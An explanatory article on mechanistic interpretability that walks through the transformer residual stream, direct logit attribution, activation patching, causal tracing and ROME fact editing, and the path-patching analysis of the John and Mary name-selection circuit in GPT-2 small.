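# Locating the circuits that select a language model's answer, and whether they carry over between models

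## Transformer layers, components and circuits

A circuit is a small set of parts of a neural network that together produce one behaviour. In language models, the behaviour studied is often the choice of an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have traced such choices to particular parts, mostly in the middle and late layers. Their work raises the questions of which parts select the answer and whether a circuit found in one model also exists in another.

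Two prompts illustrate the problem. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences of this kind in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The task has been a standard test case ever since, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses this exact wording. The second prompt is a four-option question, "Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth Answer:", which the model should continue with "B". A model can solve the first prompt by copying a word from the text. For the second, it also has to know a fact and find the letter beside the correct option.

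### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2), and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Researchers usually describe circuits in terms of these components, the heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Qwen3-4B, one of three models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) analyzes, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152.

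A layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It adds to them. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel between the layers: every component reads from it and adds its own output back in. After the last layer $L$, the vector at a given position is

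$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $a_{\ell,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block.

Much of circuit research relies on the residual stream being a sum of component outputs. A component in layer 30 can directly read what a component in layer 3 wrote, without the layers in between passing it along. Information stays in the stream until some component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small part of the stream, so two heads can write in separate directions without interfering with each other.

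The model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, which is called the answer position. Researchers therefore look mainly at what reaches the residual stream there. In the John and Mary prompt, this token is "to", and in the planet question it is the final colon.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. The residual stream at "to" begins with the vector for the word "to", which contains no information about who is in the story. The information that makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John" must therefore arrive through attention heads, which is one reason so much of the literature on answer selection studies them.

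Each head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues showed that they separate cleanly. One job settles where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the position that will receive information and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and a function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The other job settles what the head copies. A value matrix $W_V$ extracts something from each position's stream $x_s$, and an output matrix $W_O$ turns it into an addition to the receiving stream. With $A_{t,s}$ for the weight that position $t$ puts on position $s$, the head adds

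$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

GPT-2 small has heads that fit this description almost literally. At the end of the John and Mary prompt, the three heads that most directly favour the right answer put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the name that should come next. To check what these heads copy, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices and read off the tokens the result would promote. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

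A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that finds no match still has to put its attention somewhere. Gao and Gao found that some heads then attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing in particular. A head that is idle on one prompt can therefore still be essential on another.

Heads also work in sequence. An earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, keys or values, and so change where that head attends or what it copies. In the John and Mary prompt, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to alter the queries of the name-copying heads, which then attend less to "John".

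MLP blocks work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a larger set of values, called neurons (often four times the stream's dimension), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual division of labour, in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. On this account, MLP blocks would be largely responsible for recalling that Mercury is the closest planet, and only heads can bring the letter "B" to the answer position.

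Researchers understand MLP blocks less well than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their models, and Wang and colleagues built their account of the John and Mary task from heads alone. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first. A diagram made only of heads can therefore describe the heads correctly and still omit computation that the task needs.

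Newer models modify these components. In Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its MLP blocks into many "experts", only some of which run on a given token. The outputs of the heads and experts are still added to the residual stream, so the sum above holds.

### From the final vector to the answer

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

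The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which makes it a convenient measure of a choice between two answers. Across 100,000 sentences of the John and Mary type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was only 49%, so much of the rest must have gone to words that were neither name, which the logit difference ignores.

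Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too. For a right answer $y$ and a wrong answer $y'$,

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell,r} w\cdot a_{\ell,r} + \sum_{\ell} w\cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

Here $w$ is the direction that separates the two answers (the difference between their unembedding vectors, adjusted for fixed factors in the normalisation), and $\rho$ is the size of the final vector. Each term is one component's direct contribution towards one answer or the other. Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution.

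Gao and Gao did this full accounting for Qwen3-4B. They gave the model twelve sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then asked it to label a new one. The right label's logit was 0.68 higher than the wrong label's on average, making it about twice as probable. Heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 to that lead, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLP blocks contributed −0.11. The other contributions nearly cancelled out. The sum of all the contributions differed from the model's actual lead by 0.045 on average. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a similar split of the logits had an error of at most 0.0001.

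Each head's contribution can be split further by the token it came from, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) did this, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the same expansion. For the John and Mary prompt, this would show how much of a head's contribution towards the answer "Mary" came from the word "Mary" in the prompt.

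Direct logit attribution divides a logit exactly among a model's components, but it credits only the last component to write each contribution. When Gao and Gao changed their prompts so that the other label became correct, the lead moved by −1.33, and heads in layers 21 to 29 directly contributed only −0.36 of this. In a separate experiment, however, patching in the outputs that twenty of these heads produce on a prompt with the opposite answer (activation patching) reproduced about 60% of the change. These heads fetch the label, and much of what they fetch affects the logits only through later components. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that some late heads in Google's Gemma made no direct contribution at all, but removing them still shifted the model's preference between the signs, because they act through later MLP blocks.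 A low score in direct logit attribution is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

The logit lens applies the same idea to the stream as a whole. It multiplies the vector at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. Apart from the rescaling, the result is the sum of all direct contributions up to that layer. Applying the lens to the John and Mary prompt layer by layer would show where "Mary" overtakes "John". Predictions from early layers are usually diffuse or unrelated, and later layers narrow them down.

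The logit lens (2020) assumes that middle layers encode information in the form the output step uses, but sometimes they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper proposed the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer. According to Barez and colleagues, this correction tends to skip intermediate steps and show something close to the final output. They also describe a 2026 alternative, the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's vector by its average effect on the model's later outputs. It is most informative in the middle of the network, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading a layer still does not establish how the model uses the information there. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token the logit lens ranks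 highest at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never rank highest.

### Circuits

A model's whole computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea with features as nodes. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a curve in an image. Wang and colleagues used whole components as nodes, and this coarser version is still the usual way to describe how a language model selects an answer. Some recent work uses features again and traces a graph for a single prompt.

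Even the coarser graph is large. Any head can read from any head in an earlier layer, which gives 9,504 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. That count excludes MLP blocks and doesn't separate queries, keys and values. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the John and Mary task has 26 heads.

A circuit is defined for a particular task, which consists of a set of prompts and a metric. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and used the logit difference as their main metric. The metric determines which components can be identified as part of the circuit. A head that promotes names in general, raising "Mary" and "John" equally, contributes nothing directly to the logit difference, although the model might not produce a name without it. Likewise, in the planet question, a component that makes the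 model answer with a letter cancels out of the difference between "B" and "C". The logit difference therefore isolates the computation that chooses between the answers, which is the usual target of these studies, but leaves out other computation the model needs to answer.

### Why location matters

A behavioural test shows how a model responds to the inputs in the test. A model could do well on four-option questions because it finds the right option, or partly because it favours a letter that happens to be correct often in that test. A researcher who knows which components select the letter can check what information reaches them, and has some basis for predicting what happens when the options are reordered. Wang and colleagues list predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and fixing errors among the reasons for studying models' internals. Barez and colleagues survey attempts to use internal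 findings to monitor models and edit what they know.

Locating a component involved in a behaviour does not guarantee control over that behaviour. In the study of sign errors, the strongest single attention head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLP blocks, and removing it did not flip the sign in any of 147 cases.

The practical value of a finding also depends on whether it carries over between models. Developers constantly retrain and replace models, and a monitor built around particular heads is of little use if the next model does the same task with other components or by another method. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed a hypothesis they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They described the claim as deliberately speculative, and their evidence came from vision models. For example, they had found curve-detecting neurons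 in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. Whether something similar is true of the heads and MLP blocks of language models has to be tested separately, and the answer depends partly on whether "analogous" means only the same algorithm or also the same internal representations.

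## Measuring one component's effect: activation patching and causal tracing

To compare circuits between models, researchers first need to find which components matter in each model. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's output partway through the model's computation, runs the later layers with the replacement, and records how much the answer changes. This change is the component's causal effect, and it includes effects through later components, which direct logit attribution misses. The size of the effect depends on the prompts, the replacement and how the researcher measures the answer.

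### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts about landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the outputs of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome" instead of "Paris".
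3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the stored output from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the patched run favours "Paris" more than the corrupted run does, the component's output usually contains information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum and that later layers use. Repeating the patched run for each component measures each one's effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them all takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

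To compare effects across prompts, researchers express each one as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With LD for the logit difference,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The score is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7, so the patch closes 70% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean preference. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards "Rome".

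The scores of different components need not add up to 1. If an early head affects the answer only through a later head, restoring either one might score 0.7, because both patches restore the same signal.

A patch can also get a positive score by damaging the model's computation. In the example, a patch that only erased the model's preference between the two cities would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.4, without restoring any information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. A patch that restores the right information should raise the logit for "Paris" as well as lower the logit for "Rome".

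### Restoring and corrupting

The patch above restores a component's clean output in a corrupted run, which tests whether that output is sufficient to bring the answer back. A researcher can also insert a corrupted output into a clean run, which tests whether the clean output is necessary to keep the answer.

The two tests can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that reads from two others, A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one brings the answer back, and corrupting either one alone does nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. Many heads depend on earlier heads, and some components duplicate others or make up for them when they fail (self-repair). Patching in only one direction may therefore miss part of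 a circuit.

Ablation is closely related to corrupting. It removes a component's contribution from a clean run, and the variants differ in what they put in its place:

| Intervention | Value inserted | Run that receives it | What a large effect indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring (denoising) | Output from the clean run | Corrupted | The output is enough to bring back much of the answer |
| Corrupting (noising, resample ablation) | Output from the corrupted run | Clean | The model needs what differs between the two prompts |
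| Mean ablation | Average output over many prompts | Clean | The model needs something specific to this prompt |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Clean | The model needs some part of the output, perhaps only a constant part |

Zero ablation is the hardest to interpret because an output of zero has no special meaning to the later layers. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may have adapted to that vector during training. Setting the head's output to zero could then break the model even though the head carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but it can still produce combinations of values that never occurred in training. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between prompts in most situations, since it usually keeps the model closer to normal operation and lets the researcher choose which difference to study.

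### Total and direct effect

Patching a component measures its total effect, which includes everything that later components do in response. The direct effect is what remains if the later components keep their old outputs. For a head whose output changes from $a^{\text{corrupted}}$ to $a^{\text{clean}}$, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\, w\cdot\left(a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

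where $w$ is again the direction that separates the two answers and $\rho$ the size of the final vector. This is the difference between two direct logit attributions. If a patch raises the logit difference by 3.5 and the direct effect is 0.5, the other 3.0 comes through later components. The label-fetching heads that Gao and Gao studied in Qwen3-4B are a real case of heads with a larger total than direct effect.

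"Total effect" and "indirect effect" have different meanings in causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind the method. There, the total effect is the whole change caused by corrupting the input, and the indirect effect is the part of that change that passes through one chosen state. A state's indirect effect in this sense is therefore close to what circuit researchers call a component's total effect.

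### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known early use of patching on language models followed the mediation tradition. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continued with "Seattle".

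They added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt for each fact. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten different noise samples. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

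They then ran the noised prompt repeatedly, each time restoring the residual stream at one token and one layer. Restoration had the strongest effects at the answer position in the last layers, as expected, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at that subject token raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect, although the rest of the subject was still noisy.

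Meng and colleagues next restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the answer position, with its largest effect around layer 32.

To test the role of the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token in their corrupted state and restored the residual stream as before. Restoring it in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers still worked. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. The early state therefore seems to matter mainly because the MLP blocks process it, and by the higher layers they have already added the information needed for the answer. Meng and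 colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorised facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the answer position.

The pattern is an average, and some facts do not fit it. When the model recalled who developed Windows Media Player, the decisive token was the first one in the name, "Windows". In some prompts that the model completed with low confidence, no part of the subject was decisive.

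To test whether the MLP weights store facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a lookup table. The key $k_*$ is the block's typical set of neuron values at the last token of the subject. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, which an optimiser finds, that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

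$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the block receives on ordinary text. The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In a test of 7,500 false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on almost every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it gave the right answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at around layer 18, among the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

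### Noise, metrics and windows

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise, measured probability and restored windows of ten layers. Other researchers make these three choices differently. Zhang and Nanda varied all three on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and on several other tasks, including the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small.

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with matched subjects. When they corrupted prompts with noise instead, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak near layer 16. Across window sizes, this peak was two to five times higher than the one with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the matched prompts gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the noise result was an illusion.

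They did find signs that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. In an ordinary John and Mary prompt, the name-copying heads attend mainly to the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads shift their attention to it. Noise on the second "John" instead divided their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the signal from the earlier heads that direct this attention scored 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that much weaker noise barely lowered the probability of the right answer, leaving too small a gap to trace.

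Patching with matched prompts can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same prompt shows where it represents the language. In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name-copying heads when they corrupted only the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three heads.

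The choice of metric can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's logit. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" had already reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection, but they detected both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

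Measuring probability also makes equal contributions to a logit look unequal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In factual recall, the last subject token seemed to matter most. Using matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at this token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

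Restoring a window of layers together makes peaks look sharper. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers in a window may produce part of their effect jointly. Restoring them all also keeps corrupted information from entering through the layers in between. A peak that Meng and colleagues plotted at layer 17 is therefore a joint effect of layers 13 to 22, so it does not show that layer 17 is decisive by itself.

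Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts where possible, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before windows of layers. Their results weaken the claim that factual recall is sharply concentrated but do not refute the broader pattern. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the original kind of tracing on four newer models, two of which generate text by filling in masked words, and found the same two regions in all four. In the two masked-word models, they also set the MLP outputs to zero in clean runs. This test adds no noise, and it ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. It used windows of ten layers, so it cannot show how narrow the region is.

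### Tracing and editing

ROME's developers used tracing to choose which layer to edit, and the method's success seemed to confirm the tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing success on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts with a large tracing effect there.

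Tracing effects did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation could be that ROME's success varied little between layers. It achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with other measures of success, such as whether edits carried over to paraphrases, and with tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject,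 a task designed to resemble tracing. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

One reply is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggested this themselves, and Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that it did so before the edit. An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens first showed signs of "South Africa" as Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany"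 was the top prediction by layer 24. Reaching the answer so much earlier suggests that the edit bypassed the usual recall process.

Hase and colleagues also argued that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, whereas editing shows where changing the weights has the desired effect. They did not reject the finding that MLP blocks at the last subject token matter for recall, and they noted that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. On this reading, their result undermines the use of edits as proof of location, but not the tracing measurements themselves.

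Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the case against treating a successful edit as proof of location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B by editing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. A simple intervention on these heads made the model more truthful than the same intervention on random sets of heads. When they optimised the edits, however, random sets often did just as well, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were also as effective. The experiment provides little evidence about causal tracing itself, because Wang and Veitch selected the 16 heads with classifiers rather than patching, but it does show that a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless edits elsewhere fail.

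Other recent work suggests that tracing gives some guidance about which layers of a model to edit, but little about which layer to edit for a particular fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models. They found that one fixed layer usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact, and that which fixed layer worked best depended mostly on the model. Layers they selected by tracing did better than random ones, but usually worse than layers they selected by a gradient-based method. On one dataset of biographies, edits to GPT-2 XL had an accuracy of 0.69 at the layer selected by tracing, 0.83 at the best fixed layer and 0.89 at the best layer for each fact.

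How well the traced layers match the best layers for editing also varies between models. Park and Jo averaged the tracing effect and editing success at each layer over many facts. Across layers, the two had a correlation of 0.98 in one masked-word model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. In Dream, edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

The layer that causal tracing identifies for a single fact may change with the wording of the prompt. When Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, the layer with the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL was 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. They tried too few prompts to show how common this is.

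Developers of editing methods still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects a block of layers this way for each of six models. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. But *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that ROME lost only a little performance without its localisation step. Testing edits at different layers is more reliable than inferring the best layer from a trace.

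### Carrying information and computing it

A high patching score shows that a component's output carries information that affects the answer, but not that the component computed that information. Restoring the final vector at the answer position always gives a score of 1, because that vector determines the answer. In causal tracing, restoring the initial vectors of all the subject's tokens also gives 1, because it removes the noise, even though the model has not yet retrieved any facts at that point. A component between these two points might pass on the identity of the Space Needle, pass on the answer "Seattle", or convert one into the other. Meng and colleagues needed the extra experiment with frozen MLP blocks to argue that those blocks do the conversion.

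Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, because that output already includes the effect of the head. Restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Corrupting the components one at a time in a clean run finds the head and the neuron, but also the initial vectors of both words, which only supply the input. To learn what each part does, a researcher can corrupt "Nobel" and "Peace" separately, or patch only the signal that travels from one component to another.

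A low score is also ambiguous, because another component may have compensated for the patch, or the patched component may do the same necessary work on both prompts. For example, a researcher could make "A" the right answer to the planet question by swapping Venus and Mercury in the list of options. If a component wrote "Mercury" at the answer position before later heads looked up the matching letter, that component's output would be the same in both runs. Patching it would score 0, even if the model needed it to find the right letter.

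## Finding a whole circuit: path patching and automatic search

Activation patching scores each component but does not show which components feed into which. Path patching shows these connections by patching them one at a time. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find their circuit for the John and Mary task, and later researchers automated the search.

### Patching one connection

Path patching needs two prompts, plus a sender and a receiver inside the model. The sender is an attention head, and the receiver is either the final residual stream or one input of a later head (its queries, keys or values). Wang and colleagues used ordinary John and Mary sentences as the original prompts. They paired each with a second prompt containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", in which no name repeats and no answer stands out.

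To measure how much a head in layer 8 affects the answer through the queries of a head in layer 9, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the three-name prompt and freeze every other head at its original output. MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute as usual. Record the queries that the receiver would now use.
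3. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded queries in the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads are frozen in step 2, so the sender's change cannot reach the receiver through a third head. A large fall in the logit difference therefore means the model relies on this connection. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is close to the direct effect described earlier, but it also includes routes through later MLP blocks.

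### The John and Mary circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked for heads that directly affected the logits, worked out what information those heads used, and then looked for the heads that supplied it. The 26 heads they found fall into seven classes. GPT-2 small's layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Class | Heads | Layers | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
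| Name movers | 3 | 9, 10 | "to" | Copy a name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 10, 11 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9 to 11 | "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | "to" | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | Second "John" | Detect the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
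| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | Second "John" | Detect the repetition by attending to the first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |

Only five heads had a large effect on the logits through the direct path to the output. Three were the name-copying heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, and two were the heads that lower the right name's logit. These negative heads attend to names in the same way as the name movers but write the opposite of what they read. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when those predictions are wrong.

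The name movers' attention determines which name they copy, so Wang and colleagues next patched paths into their queries. They found four influential heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These four are called S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the second clause, the repeated name. They place about half of their attention on the second "John" and pass on two signals from there, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred.

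Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that changed only one of them. The normal logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the name was unrelated but the position was right, and to −0.99 when the name was right but the positions of the two names were swapped, so the model preferred "John". Inverting both signals gave −3.16. The position signal matters more, so these heads work largely by signalling a position in the sentence.

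The position signal comes from heads active at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, using information that previous-token heads have left there. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated text by promoting "B" after "A B ... A". Here they signal a repetition instead. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

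### Testing the proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested the 26 heads together. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over three-name prompts and left the MLP blocks intact. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test of faithfulness isn't demanding, since a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

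A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They still behaved alike when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore omits parts that matter once certain heads are gone. They also checked the circuit for unnecessary heads and found that removing any head, after first removing a suitable set of others, changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

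The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second clause made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead, whose name was already repeated, lowered the error rate from 0.7% to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues noted that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result fits their account.

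Path patching can also test a hypothesis about many connections at once. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, showed how to do this for any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the residual stream. Its output for input $x$ is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test whether the second layer uses what the first layer wrote, a researcher changes only the occurrence that passes through both layers:

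$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

If the output hardly changes when $x'$ is another prompt, that path is unimportant.

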